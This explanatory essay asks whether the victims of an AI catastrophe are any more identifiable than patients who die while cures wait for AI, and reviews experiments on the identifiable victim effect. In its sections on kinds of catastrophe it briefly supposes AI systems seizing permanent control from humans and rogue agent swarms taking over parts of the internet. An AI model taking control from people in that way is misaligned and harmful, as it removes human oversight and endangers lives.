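# Why the victims of an AI catastrophe are also statistical rather than identifiable

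## What is the complaint about unseen victims, and what is the reply?

Both sides of the debate over whether to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) argue about deaths that have not happened. Advocates of a slower pace fear that advanced AI systems could kill a great many people, possibly everyone. Opponents expect the same systems to speed up medicine, and they point out that a slowdown would lead to *delay deaths*, meaning deaths that an earlier AI-assisted cure would have prevented.

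Many opponents of slowing AI development also complain that policymakers overlook patients who die waiting for treatments not yet invented, because nobody can identify those patients, while everybody can picture a catastrophe. One reply is that nobody can identify the people an AI catastrophe would kill either.

The complaint about unseen victims is an old one, but the quarrel grew much louder in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the leading AI laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Within days, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk of SpaceX, had called for AI development to slow down, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe a hoax.

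### The complaint

One of the bluntest versions of the complaint comes from Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist who cofounded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths which the missing AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He names car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix, but doesn't estimate how many people a given delay would kill. He also counts the Precautionary Principle among his enemies. Roughly, this is the principle that people should hold back a technology that might do grave harm until they have good evidence that it is safe. He believes the principle has already done enormous damage by blocking nuclear power.

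The word "murder" is stronger than the argument requires. A murderer means to kill somebody, but a legislator who votes for slower AI development intends nobody's death and could not name one person who will die because of the vote. Without the word, the argument still makes a serious claim about consequences, which is that slower AI development delays cures and more people die as a result.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) quantifies that claim in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, noting that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. He is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom writes that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He likens AI development to a patient with severe heart disease considering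 a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk. A patient who refuses surgery still faces a small risk every day, and that risk accumulates.

Bostrom only partly supports Andreessen, since many of his calculations favour a short pause just before the most powerful systems go into use. The figure of 170,000 deaths a day also covers everyone who dies, whereas delay causes a death only if a faster programme would have produced the right treatment, carried it through clinical trials and got it to that patient in time. Bostrom expects trials and distribution to hold back the medical gains from AI systems that fall just short of general intelligence. The daily figure is therefore roughly an upper limit on the deaths a day's delay could cause at present death rates, and the real number depends on forecasts that nobody can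 yet check.

People still make this argument. The LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) repeats Bostrom's reversal of the book title and says that never developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would be a worse fate than even a moderate risk to humanity's existence.

These writers mainly claim that delay kills. It is a further claim, about psychology and politics, that people overlook the deaths because they cannot see them. The *seen-unseen asymmetry* is the claim that decision-makers give visible harms too much weight and invisible ones too little. It comes from the French economist Frédéric Bastiat, who in 1850 urged his readers to look past a policy's visible effects to its invisible ones. Andreessen lists Bastiat among the "patron saints" at the end of his manifesto.

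Drug approval is the standard example. Suppose a regulator approves a new heart drug, and it poisons 50 patients. Doctors report the cases, newspapers print the victims' photographs, and a committee summons the regulator to explain. Now suppose instead that the drug is safe and effective, but the regulator demands two more years of trials, and 5,000 patients die whom the drug would have saved. Their death certificates list heart failure, their families don't know they have anything to complain about, and no committee meets. An official who wants to keep the job will learn to fear the first mistake more than the second, although the second killed a hundred times as many people.

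The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* applies this reasoning to AI rules. Scientists who never start and entrepreneurs who choose duller work leave no trace, so nobody will ever know what regulation prevented. The losses in that article are careers and inventions, while those in Kevin Frazier's *When Good Intentions Kill Cures* are patients' lives. Frazier imagines a start-up in St. Louis that by 2028 has trained a model to spot pancreatic cancer six months earlier than the best radiologists can. The model never leaves the laboratory, because a state law drafted in 2025 subjects every "automated decision system" to the same annual bias audit. The story is hypothetical, and a clumsy statute that blocks a narrow medical tool is very different from a slowdown aimed at the most powerful general systems. Still, the story shows how a rule could kill people without anybody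 noticing.

### Identified and statistical victims

The vocabulary for faceless victims comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), he asks the reader to imagine a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. Small donations will swamp the post office. He then imagines a report that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate and preventable deaths will rise by a barely perceptible amount. Few people will weep over that or give money, even though the girl gains only a few months and the tax might save many people for years.

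The girl is an *identified victim*, meaning that people know before they decide that she is the one who will be harmed. The additional people who die in hospital are *statistical victims*, people who will or may be harmed but whom nobody can single out before the decision. Psychologists use the term *identifiable victim effect* for the reported tendency to give more help to one identified person than to statistical victims.

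Statistical victims are real people, even though nobody can identify them. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs*, a paper on how to put a price on public safety, describes a scheme that lowers each person's chance of death by one in ten thousand across a population of 100,000. The scheme should save about ten lives. Each of the people saved has a name and a family, but nobody will ever learn who they were.

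A preference for the identified victim is not necessarily a mistake. The economist Robert Frank, in a passage that Econlib reproduces, recalls Schelling's observation that communities will spend millions to rescue a person trapped in a mine and then refuse $200,000 for a highway guardrail that would save one life a year on average. According to Frank, Schelling denied that this was economically irrational, because a community may value avoiding a small risk on the road differently from rescuing a known person in distress. The complaint about AI therefore holds only if responding more strongly to identifiable victims is an error and the victims of a catastrophe are the identifiable ones.

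The complaint also tends to confuse being identified with being seen. Before the heart drug was approved, nobody could have said which 50 patients it would poison, so they were statistical victims, just as the 5,000 were. They became visible afterwards, when doctors traced their injuries to the drug. The regulator feared the first mistake because of what the public would be able to see later, not because it knew anything different about the two groups of patients at the time.

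### Three kinds of catastrophe

"AI catastrophe" can refer to different events, and the argument's conclusion depends on which one is meant. *Extinction* means the death of every human. In a *takeover*, AI systems permanently take control from humans, some of whom may survive. A *recoverable disaster* causes mass death but leaves human institutions working. For example, an AI-assisted epidemic might kill millions but leave governments, courts and hospitals functioning.

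Public discussion mixes these categories. *'I told you so' will be too late*, a 2026 Irish Times column in favour of slowing down, argues that people can see the danger without fearing extinction, because swarms of rogue agents might take over large parts of the internet. That is a "takeover" in the everyday sense, but under the definitions above it would be one only if humans lost control permanently. If it killed many people and humans then regained control, it would be a recoverable disaster.

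### The reply

The day after Andreessen's manifesto appeared, *Fortune* columnist Meyer (2023) responded with two questions in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The first was whether anyone was seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine. If nobody is, a slowdown might cause few deaths from delay. This objection is weaker against Bostrom, who expects the great medical gains to come from the same general systems that advocates of a slowdown want to slow. Meyer's second question was about the lives that AI could "just as theoretically end".

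The word "theoretically" is important because, when the decision is made, the patients AI would save and the people it would kill both exist as projections. If the patients count as neglected human beings, so do the people AI would kill.

Meyer did not develop the thought, and the reply does not appear to have a standard fuller statement that later writers cite. Its nearest neighbours make a different argument. Katja Grace, who wants to convey the costs of unchecked AI development to the public, is one example: KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, writes that the stakes of over-regulation are minuscule beside those of under-regulation. That is a claim about the size of the two dangers, and it could be true or false whatever anyone can see. The reply about faceless victims needs setting out on its own:

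1. According to the complaint, decision-makers neglect delay deaths, and favour the victims of an AI catastrophe, because the people who would die of delay are statistical victims.
2. Before the decision whether to slow AI, nobody can single out the people who would die of delay.
3. Before the same decision, nobody can single out the people who would die in an AI catastrophe.
4. A property that both groups share cannot explain, or justify, favouring one of them over the other.
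5. Therefore the statistical character of the victims gives no reason to think that decision-makers favour the victims of catastrophe, and no reason to correct the balance towards the victims of delay.

Premise 2 comes from the complaint itself. Premise 3 looks safe, judging by how the people most worried about AI talk. The Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the odds that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, The Week reported, and the OpenAI safety researcher Marcus Williams put the risk at 70 per cent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Both men give the probability of an event without identifying anyone who is going to die. Although anyone can name people who would die in an extinction, since everybody would, nobody knows beforehand that it will happen, and so nobody knows that any particular person will be killed.

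The first premise is the one to challenge, because it treats identification as the only source of the supposed favouritism, and a defender of the complaint can deny this. A burning city might grip people who could not name one of its inhabitants, and films might do more than individual faces to make catastrophe vivid. If catastrophe is vivid for reasons like these, the conclusion still holds within its limits, but policymakers might be biased anyway. Whether they are is a question for experiments and surveys.

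A defender of the complaint can also fall back on what people will see afterwards, rather than what they know beforehand, as in the case of the heart drug. The complaint then keeps some of its force for a recoverable disaster, because an official who foresaw the funerals, inquiries and ruined careers might well guard against that disaster more carefully than against deaths caused gradually by delay. This reasoning doesn't extend to extinction, since nobody would be left to hold an inquiry.

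The reply does answer the charge of bias. Andreessen's side can no longer claim that a fair-minded person must give the patients extra weight merely because they are statistical. Advocates of slowing can't claim extra weight for their victims either, since those victims are also statistical. But the reply cannot show which group is larger. Suppose that a five-year slowdown would cause a million deaths through delay, and that it would save either ten thousand or a hundred million lives in expectation (the number who would die in a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the slowdown prevents it). The slowdown looks terrible on the first figure and excellent on the second, yet all the victims are statistical in both cases, and the five steps above apply equally to each. Those steps also don't show whether slowing AI would make it any safer.

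The reply often comes with a separate claim that nobody could correct the mistake after a completed catastrophe, while a society that slowed AI for too long could notice and speed up again. The headline in The Irish Times sums up the first part, since "I told you so" needs a speaker and a listener. Grace compares those who fear an endless halt to a person on fire who does not want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. wolajacy disagrees, and thinks a pause would probably scare off investors and bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. Even a prompt change of policy would only stop the toll from growing, and would not bring back anybody who had died in the meantime. The claim applies in full to extinction but less fully to a takeover, whose survivors might know what had gone wrong and have no power to change it.

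## In what sense are the victims on each side statistical?

The reply is right that nobody can identify the victims on either side beforehand, but the reason differs for each side.

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, noted that most writers treat identified and statistical victims as simple opposites. They thought this was misleading because an identified victim, such as a child stuck down a well, differs from a statistical one in several ways at once. The public learns a lot about her, she will almost certainly die if nobody acts, she is the only person in the group in danger, and people hear of her after the accident rather than before it. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling (2000), in *The Rights of Statistical People*, found that the idea of a statistical life also combines separate features in the regulation of hazards. On one common understanding,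 she wrote, a life is statistical when nobody can identify the person and the estimate of the risk is uncertain.

People call a victim "statistical" when they don't know whether anybody will die, who will die, or whether anybody could trace the death to the decision afterwards. For the argument about AI, it helps to separate these questions, because one can be unanswered while the others have clear answers.

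### A town of 1,000 people

Imagine a town of 1,000 people that might face any of three dangers.

In case A, the clinic has 1,000 doses of a vaccine, ten of which are lethal. Every resident takes one dose, so exactly ten people will die, but nobody can tell the lethal doses from the safe ones.

In case B, a dam stands above the town. It has a 1 per cent chance of bursting this year, and if it bursts, everyone will drown.

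In case C, a tunnel has collapsed on ten miners. The shift register lists their names, and all ten will die unless somebody digs them out.

Expected deaths are ten in every case, because the doses and the collapsed tunnel each kill ten people for certain and the dam carries a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths. The doses and the dam also impose the same 1 per cent risk on each resident, so a resident who cared only about her own survival would have no reason to fear one more than the other. The collapsed tunnel puts ten people in mortal danger and poses no risk to the other 990.

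Suppose the town clerk tries to list the dead in advance. For the doses, he knows the list will have ten names, but there are about 260 sextillion (2.6 × 10²³) ways to choose ten people from 1,000. For the dam, there are only two possible lists, a blank sheet and the full register of residents, but he doesn't know which will be correct.

The vaccine and the dam both have an expected toll of ten deaths, but the uncertainty is different. The vaccine will kill ten residents, though we don't know which ones. The dam will kill either nobody or 1,000 people whose identities we already know.

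Heinzerling describes a second way of thinking about statistical lives, which treats them as a sum of small risks rather than as lives. She rejects it as a reason for protecting people less. As a description, it fits the dam fairly well, because 99 times in 100 none of the ten expected deaths occurs, but it fits the doses badly. Her own numerical example, in which a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk, could describe either kind of case. The expected toll is one death. If the risks are independent, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies, and otherwise the toll is probably one, two or three. If a single event threatens everyone together, the toll is almost certainly zero but could be a million.

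Case A simplifies real life by fixing the number of deaths at exactly ten. If each resident instead ran a separate 1 per cent risk, deaths would still average ten and would fall between four and sixteen about 96 per cent of the time. The chance that everybody survived would be about one in 23,000. Case A is therefore a fair picture of any danger that strikes many people independently, as heart disease mostly does. Case B represents a danger with one cause that strikes everybody together.

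*Underprotection of unpredictable statistical lives compared to predictable ones* (Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of statistical lives. They are *predictable* when someone can forecast fairly accurately how many will be lost, and *unpredictable* when a decision will most likely affect nobody but has a small chance of killing many people. Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt argue in the abstract that society usually takes more care to protect the predictable kind. If they are right, this counts against the complaint about unseen patients, whose deaths seem more predictable than those from an AI catastrophe.

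A measure of how concentrated a risk is can miss this distinction. Jenni and Loewenstein suggest replacing the two categories, identified and statistical, with a continuum. At one end a low risk is spread over a whole population, and at the other every member of a group is certain to die. They give the example of 120 people who are likely to die in a plane crash this year. Before the crash they are 120 among the millions who fly, and afterwards they are 120 of the 120 on board. The continuum correctly puts the miners at one end, but it puts the doses and the dam at the same point, because each resident's risk is 1 per cent in both. Those two cases differ in whether the residents' fates are independent or linked.

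A victim can also be determined without being known. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) asked people in Pittsburgh to donate towards a house for one of four needy families. Some letters said that the charity had already chosen the family and others that it would choose later, but no letter named the family. People gave more when the charity had already chosen. The same distinction applies to the clinic, although the clerk can't name a victim in either case. If the clinic has already put a resident's name on each dose, ten particular people are doomed today, whereas if a nurse will hand the doses out at random tomorrow, no particular person is doomed yet.

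In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, the philosopher Korbinian Rüger (2018) takes two vaccine cases from Johann Frick and adds a third. The first vaccine gives each of a million children an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. The second is certain to fail 1,000 children whom doctors have already identified. Rüger's vaccine is also certain to fail 1,000 children. Doctors have tested every child, but a computer failure has destroyed the link between the results and the children, so they know exactly how many children the vaccine will fail but not which ones.

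Frick would contrast "we know that someone will die" with "there is someone whom we know will die". The philosophers disagree about how much this contrast matters morally, but it distinguishes the cases well. The first phrase describes the doses and the second describes the miners. Neither describes the dam, since nobody knows whether anyone in the town will die.

### Patients who already have a name

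People die in large and steady numbers whatever the AI laboratories do, but only some of those deaths, and perhaps none, would be delay deaths. Delay deaths are therefore less like the doses than they first appear.

Suppose forty of the 1,000 residents have the same fatal disease, and the hospital has all their names. A fast AI programme has a 50 per cent chance of producing a drug in time, and the drug would save half the patients. A slow programme would be too late to save any of them. The expected number of delay deaths is 0.5 × 20, which is again ten, but the risk is no longer spread evenly. Each of the forty has a 25 per cent chance of dying because of the delay, and the other 960 residents have no chance of it. Economists who put a value on small reductions in risk conventionally assume that the risk is small and similar across a population, according to *Statistical vs. Identified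 Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2007), although in reality it often differs between people in ways that are imperfectly known. The assumption is far from true in this example.

They are hardly faceless either. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012) counts a man lying injured in a wrecked car on a particular street corner as an identified victim, even if nobody knows his name. By that low standard, a patient with a diagnosis is easily identified as someone in danger. Her doctor knows her name, her illness and roughly how long she has, but not whether a faster AI programme would have saved her.

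Heinzerling points out that rescuers after the 1999 earthquake in Turkey knew most of the people they dug out of the rubble only by their cries for help. The rescuers didn't know their names, but they knew that somebody was in grave danger and that digging might get that person out. With the patients, both the names and the danger are known, but it is uncertain whether the proposed rescue would work.

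Fewer of today's patients would be victims of delay than it may seem. Suppose that a cure for some cancer would reach hospitals in 2032 without a slowdown and in 2037 with one. The victims of delay are the patients who would die between those dates and whom the cure would have saved. A woman whose doctors give her a year to live in 2026 will not be one of them, because she will die before either date. Bostrom remarks that death is much closer for the elderly and the gravely ill than for most people, which is true, but it also means that AI would have to produce cures very soon to help them. Many of the people who would die between 2032 and 2037 feel well today. In Kevin Frazier's story about a start-up that detects pancreatic cancer six months early, the patients who stand to gain are undiagnosed almost by definition, because the start-up sells early diagnosis.

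However, a genetic test can show that a healthy thirty-year-old carries the gene for Huntington's disease and will probably die of it in middle age. Her identity and the danger to her are known, and she has enough time for the date of a cure to matter to her. People like her come closest to being identified victims of a slowdown.

Some of the people a slowdown would affect, such as the gene carrier, already know what they are likely to die of. They are one reason to resist Orr and Wolff's argument, reported in *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis*, that the distinction between identifiable and statistical victims is pointless at the level of policy because all future patients are merely statistical. The argument is right about most of the people a slowdown would affect. Even the gene carrier can't know that a cure will come, that it would have come sooner without the slowdown,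 or that it would have worked for her.

Delay deaths also resemble the dam case, because whether AI speeds up medicine is a single gamble shared by all patients. If AI turns out to be much less useful in the clinic than its advocates expect, delay will cause almost none of the forecast deaths. If it is as good as Bostrom imagines, with cures for all diseases and therapies that reverse ageing, a long delay would cause an enormous number of deaths. The yearly number of deaths is easy to predict, but the number that earlier AI would have prevented could lie anywhere between almost none and most of them.

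The doubt remains after the patients die. If a slow programme misses its date, the hospital can list the forty patients who died, but it can't say which twenty the drug would have saved or whether there would have been a drug. Heinzerling allows for victims whom nobody can identify "perhaps even after" death, and the victims of delay fit that description. Statisticians might have more success estimating the total. If the cure does arrive in 2037 and deaths fall by 20,000 a year, they could multiply that by the five years of delay and estimate that the delay led to about 100,000 deaths, provided they are confident that the cure would otherwise have come in 2032.

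There may be no fact about which patients faster AI would have saved. In *Risking Life and Limb*, the philosopher Michael Otsuka considers risks where a victim's identity is unknowable in principle, because nothing settles who the victim would have been. A world with faster AI would differ from this one in thousands of ways by 2035, including who caught which infection and who crossed which road. Asking which patients that world would have saved may be like asking which side an untossed coin would have landed on.

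### Extinction, takeover and recoverable disaster

The table applies the three questions to delay deaths and to each kind of catastrophe.

| Event | Will anyone die? | Who would die? | Could anyone trace a death to the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay deaths | Patients certainly will, but perhaps none whom earlier AI would have saved | Partly known: doctors can name many patients, but not the ones earlier AI would have saved | Almost never for one patient; possibly for a total |
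| Extinction | Unknown | Everyone alive at the time | Nobody would be left to try |
| Takeover | Unknown, and some takeovers might kill few people | Unknown, unless it killed everybody | Survivors might manage it, if the AI systems let them |
| Recoverable disaster | Unknown | Unknown, and so is the number | Often to the AI system, less surely to the decision |

Extinction is like the dam failure, but on the scale of the planet. Bostrom's simplest model has a percentage risk of "immediate universal death" when superintelligence is launched. In his later models the risk falls as safety research advances, but everybody still lives or dies together. The 1 per cent risk in the town is only an illustration, and the researchers whose estimates The Week reported put the risk of extinction far higher. A higher probability raises the number of expected deaths but doesn't change who the possible victims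 are.

That list does change with time. Extinction in 2040 would kill children who are not yet born, but not the several hundred million people alive now who will have died of something else by then. The world's present population is therefore a very good list of victims for an extinction next year, but only a rough one for an extinction in thirty years.

The risk of extinction also can't be averaged over many cases, as the risks of other rare disasters can. Lipsitch and colleagues observe that lives which are unpredictable from one agent's point of view may become predictable for a whole society. A chemical plant with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of exploding will probably never kill anybody, but a ministry responsible for 5,000 such plants should expect about five explosions a year, which it can budget for and learn from. There is only one humanity, so the risk of extinction remains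 all-or-nothing for the world, as the risk from the dam is for the town.

A takeover is harder to classify. Everyone alive would lose control over the future, so in that respect everyone would be a victim, as in extinction. But AI systems that had seized power might kill nearly everyone, only those who resisted, or hardly anyone, and nobody can say in advance who would die. The probability of a takeover and the number of people who would die in it are also unknown. Otsuka discusses risks of this general sort, in which both the number and the identity of the victims are unknown.

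The same goes for a recoverable disaster, whose victims are faceless in the ordinary sense. Take an AI-assisted epidemic that kills three million people. Before it starts, nobody knows whether it will happen, how many it will kill or in which countries. Once it is under way, people know that it is happening but still not how many it will kill or where, and those in danger look more like the residents queuing for their vaccine. Heinzerling recalls that when poisoned Tylenol capsules reached American shops in 1982, the danger was beyond dispute after the first deaths, but nobody knew which capsules contained the cyanide or who would be next.

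Deaths are easier to trace after such a disaster than after a delay. Investigators might show that a particular AI system helped someone design the pathogen. But to blame the decision not to slow AI, they would also have to show that a slowdown would have prevented the epidemic. The same problem arises with the patients, because in both cases the answer depends on a history that never happened. A bereaved family would know what killed their daughter but not whether a different policy would have saved her.

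### How far "equally faceless" is accurate

Neither side can point to anyone in the position of the miners. Nobody can name a person today who will die because of a slowdown, or because of going ahead. In that strict sense the victims on both sides are statistical, and the reply is correct on this point.

The possible victims of extinction include the reader, the reader's family and every politician who will vote on the matter, so it is wrong to call them "equally faceless". The uncertainty is about whether extinction will happen and, for the patients, whether an earlier cure would have come and worked. Some of these patients are easier to identify than the average victim of an epidemic that hasn't started, because they already have a diagnosis, and an organised group of them could tell a committee how delay might harm them.

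The same person can be a victim on either side. A man with early Parkinson's disease might die in 2034 because a cure came too late, or in 2031 because an AI system killed everyone. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery works because a single patient faces both dangers, so neither danger has a more identifiable victim. The comparison suits extinction, which threatens everyone, including every patient. It suits a recoverable disaster less well. An epidemic, for example, might kill mostly young and healthy people who would have gained little from an early cure, while the patients who needed the cure survived.

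Given these differences, someone who accepts that both groups are statistical could still complain that people respond more strongly to a single sudden event that might kill everybody than to scattered deaths whose cause nobody can trace. Whether the differences should matter morally is a separate dispute, in which the philosopher Tomi Francis argues that preventing a small risk to many people should sometimes come before saving a few from certain harm.

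## Do people find AI catastrophe more vivid than deaths from delay?

The complaint about unseen victims depends on the claim that people care more about victims they can picture. Psychologists have tested versions of this claim for almost thirty years, mostly by asking people to rate short stories or give away a few dollars. The effect looked large in some early experiments but is close to zero in the large recent ones. Research on AI is newer and gives little sign that the public finds extinction more gripping than other dangers.

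### Experiments on identified victims

Jenni and Loewenstein wanted to know which difference between identified and statistical victims produces the extra concern for identified ones. In their first study, 127 people, mostly students in Pittsburgh, read pairs of scenarios with equal numbers of lives at stake. Eighty-six of them rated separately how much government attention each scenario deserved, and the other 41 compared the two side by side.

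One pair of scenarios tested vividness. In the plain version, a road accident had seriously injured "a person". In the other, the victim was a young secretary driving alone to spend the weekend with her parents. The details made no difference to most people who rated the scenarios separately: 64 gave them equal importance, 13 rated the anonymous victim higher and 8 rated the secretary higher.

Jenni and Loewenstein tried a stronger test in a second study, with 121 adults at Pittsburgh airport. Everyone read a news story about a person trapped in a collapsed car park after an earthquake. Some were told only the victim's sex. Others learned, for example, that he was Bob Wright, a 42-year-old teacher and basketball coach with a three-year-old son, and a third group also saw a photograph. The researchers then asked whether the city should close a nearby motorway, which carried 230,000 cars a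 day, to make the victim slightly safer. Neither the description nor the photograph increased support for closing it.

Those results count against the complaint about AI, which assumes that a vivid danger gets more than its share of attention, but they don't refute it. Jenni and Loewenstein accepted that a compelling enough victim might produce an effect, and a trapped basketball coach is much less vivid than a burning city.

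The identifiable victim effect did appear when the researchers combined all the differences in one story. They asked people to imagine running a hospital and turning down an expensive measure with a 0.1 per cent chance of saving a life. Some imagined refusing an experimental treatment for a patient, a child dying of lead poisoning. Others imagined refusing to pay for screening in the community, and a child later dying. The first group felt more responsible for the child, by about 0.8 of a point on a seven-point scale.

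Jenni and Loewenstein found that the best explanation for the effect was the share of the people at risk whom a programme would save, which they called the proportion of the *reference group*. In one scenario, a safety programme would prevent 25 of the 50,000 deaths on American roads each year. In another, it would prevent all 25 deaths a year at a single motorway interchange. The programmes saved the same number of lives, but 44 people rated the interchange programme higher and only 13 rated it lower. When people compared the two side by side, they still favoured the interchange programme by 21 to 3, so they seem to endorse the preference when they notice it. The airport study's result was in the same direction but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

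Small and Loewenstein found it surprising that proportions might explain the whole effect. They tested another possibility with a game in which some players lost their money and luckier players could give them some of their own. The luckier players knew a loser only by a number. They gave more if the number had already been drawn than if it was about to be drawn, just as the Pittsburgh donors gave more when the charity had already chosen a family.

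The best-known demonstration came from Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five dollars each to fill in a survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. One version of the letter had statistics about hunger in Africa, including food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi. Another had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. People gave an average of $1.17 after reading the statistics and $2.83 after reading about Rokia.

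Half the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. The lesson lowered the average gift to Rokia to $1.36 but hardly changed the gift to the statistical children, which averaged $1.26. In a later experiment with 159 people, putting the statistics beside Rokia's picture cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. Doing arithmetic before reading the letter also reduced gifts to Rokia without changing gifts to the statistical children.

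The students who learned about their inconsistency became consistent by caring less about the child they could see. If this finding is right, explaining the seen-unseen asymmetry may not make people care more about the victims they can't see.

But the finding may not be right. A later meta-analysis of 41 comparisons from 13 articles found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying victims and helping them, so identification accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in help. The correlation was 0.10 when the appeal identified a single person. When it identified a group, the correlation was slightly negative, although the margin of error just included zero. The effect was reliable mainly in narrow circumstances, such as when an appeal showed a photograph of a poor child who was not to blame for her situation.

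Maier, Wong and Feldman then reanalysed the same comparisons. They found moderate evidence that journals had favoured positive results, and after correcting for this they estimated the correlation at 0.002. They also repeated the Rokia study with new participants and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists this as a failed replication. Small and colleagues had estimated that identification explained about 6 per cent of the variation in gifts, whereas Maier and colleagues estimated zero, with an upper bound of 0.3 per cent.

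A second classic finding failed to replicate in 2024. Psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov had reported that a single sick child with a name and a face drew more money than an anonymous child or a group. In the replication, researchers asked 1,835 Americans how much of an imaginary five dollars they would give towards a life-saving drug. Some read about one child and some about eight, with or without names, ages and pictures. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details changed the amount. The donations were hypothetical, as they were in the original study that the researchers repeated.

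Identifying a victim probably has a small effect at most, outside a few special kinds of appeal. That weakens any version of the complaint that relies on the effect. It also makes the reply that neither side has identified victims matter less, because the bias it rules out may hardly have existed.

### When everybody is at risk

The finding about reference groups might seem to suggest that people would find extinction more vivid than deaths from delay. Extinction would kill all eight billion members of the largest group there is, so if people care about proportions, it should alarm them as much as anything could.

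Whether people find AI catastrophe more vivid than deaths from delay depends on which proportion they have in mind. Suppose that slowing AI would cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. Somebody who thinks about the event still sees everyone dying, but somebody who thinks about the policy sees that it removes only a fifth of the danger. The programme at the motorway interchange would have eliminated the danger, so slowing AI sounds more like preventing a few of the 50,000 deaths on the roads.

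Patients can also choose which total to measure deaths against. An earlier cure that saved all 20,000 people who die of a particular disease each year would prevent every death from that disease, but only about 0.03 per cent of the 62 million deaths in Bostrom's figure. Jenni and Loewenstein doubted that such differences should guide policy, because one can usually describe the same hazard with a large group or a small one. They saw no good reason to treat a disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population differently from one that kills a tenth of a population in which everyone is susceptible.

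The donation experiments are also an imperfect guide because they measure generosity towards strangers, whereas extinction would kill the donor too. People may care far more about a danger to themselves and their children, or they may prefer not to think about it.

Surveys about nuclear war collected in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) suggest that people can expect to die in a catastrophe and still worry more about prices. Americans' answers in the 1980s implied that they thought they had about a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. In one survey at the University of New Hampshire, 44 per cent of students put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at half or more, and 88 per cent did not expect or want to survive it. Over half said they took part in social and political causes, but only 12 per cent were active on anything directly related to nuclear war.

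Few Americans named nuclear war as one of the country's most important problems, except for a few years in the middle of that decade. When researchers asked people why they hadn't named it, the most common explanation was that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were happening now. The pattern seems to have lasted. In two online surveys in 2018, Americans put their chance of living through a nuclear attack that affected them at close to 50 per cent, but in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Americans named inflation as the country's most serious problem.

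Rendall suggests that many people have no concrete image of nuclear war, despite what they know about its effects. He draws on Jonathan Wiener, who argues that people neglect rare catastrophes partly because they have not experienced one. People might respond differently to AI, because AI systems visibly change from month to month, whereas governments have kept nuclear weapons for decades without using them in war again, which encourages complacency. Still, the nuclear surveys are probably the best evidence about how people treat a danger to everybody, and they do not show people neglecting ordinary concerns because of such a danger.

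### Larger numbers of victims

*Helping one or helping many?* (2019) pools 41 studies, covering 95 samples and 13,259 people, and reports that people intend to help less, and actually help less, as the group of victims grows. Psychologists call this *compassion fade*, though the name may be misleading because the analysis found no significant decline in empathy. People expected to feel less good about helping a large group and thought their help would achieve less.

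In the large replication of Kogut and Ritov's study, people offered similar amounts to one child and to eight, which is a reason for caution. We can also learn little from research on donations about how people respond to the numbers that matter for AI, because choosing between one hungry child and several is different from deciding whether eight billion deaths are worse than a million.

In one experiment that Rendall describes, participants judged a war that killed eight times as many people as another to be only twice as large. This fits a rule in which perceived size grows with the cube root of the number of deaths, since two is the cube root of eight. Suppose the same rule held for AI, and that a slowdown would cause a million deaths while extinction would kill eight billion people. Extinction would then have 8,000 times as many victims but would seem only 20 times as large.

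A single comparison between two wars cannot establish a rule over so wide a range. But if people underreact to differences between large numbers, that favors the side with the smaller toll, which with these figures would be the patients. Rendall thinks people also focus on the low probability of a rare disaster and neglect the number it would kill, which would further disadvantage the victims of extinction.

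### What worries people about AI

Few people in Britain think of AI when asked what might cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked adults to list the three most likely causes in the next hundred years, without suggesting any answers. Climate change came first, at 58 per cent, followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction at 42 per cent and pandemics at 37 per cent. AI was named by 9 per cent, about the same share as named natural disasters.

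An open question like this measures what comes to mind unaided, which is close to the complaint's sense of "vivid", but not whether people would care if somebody raised the subject. The five studies in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, with 2,147 people in the United States and China, suggest that they would. Participants saw preventing extinction as a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources, even though the median American put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at only 5 per cent.

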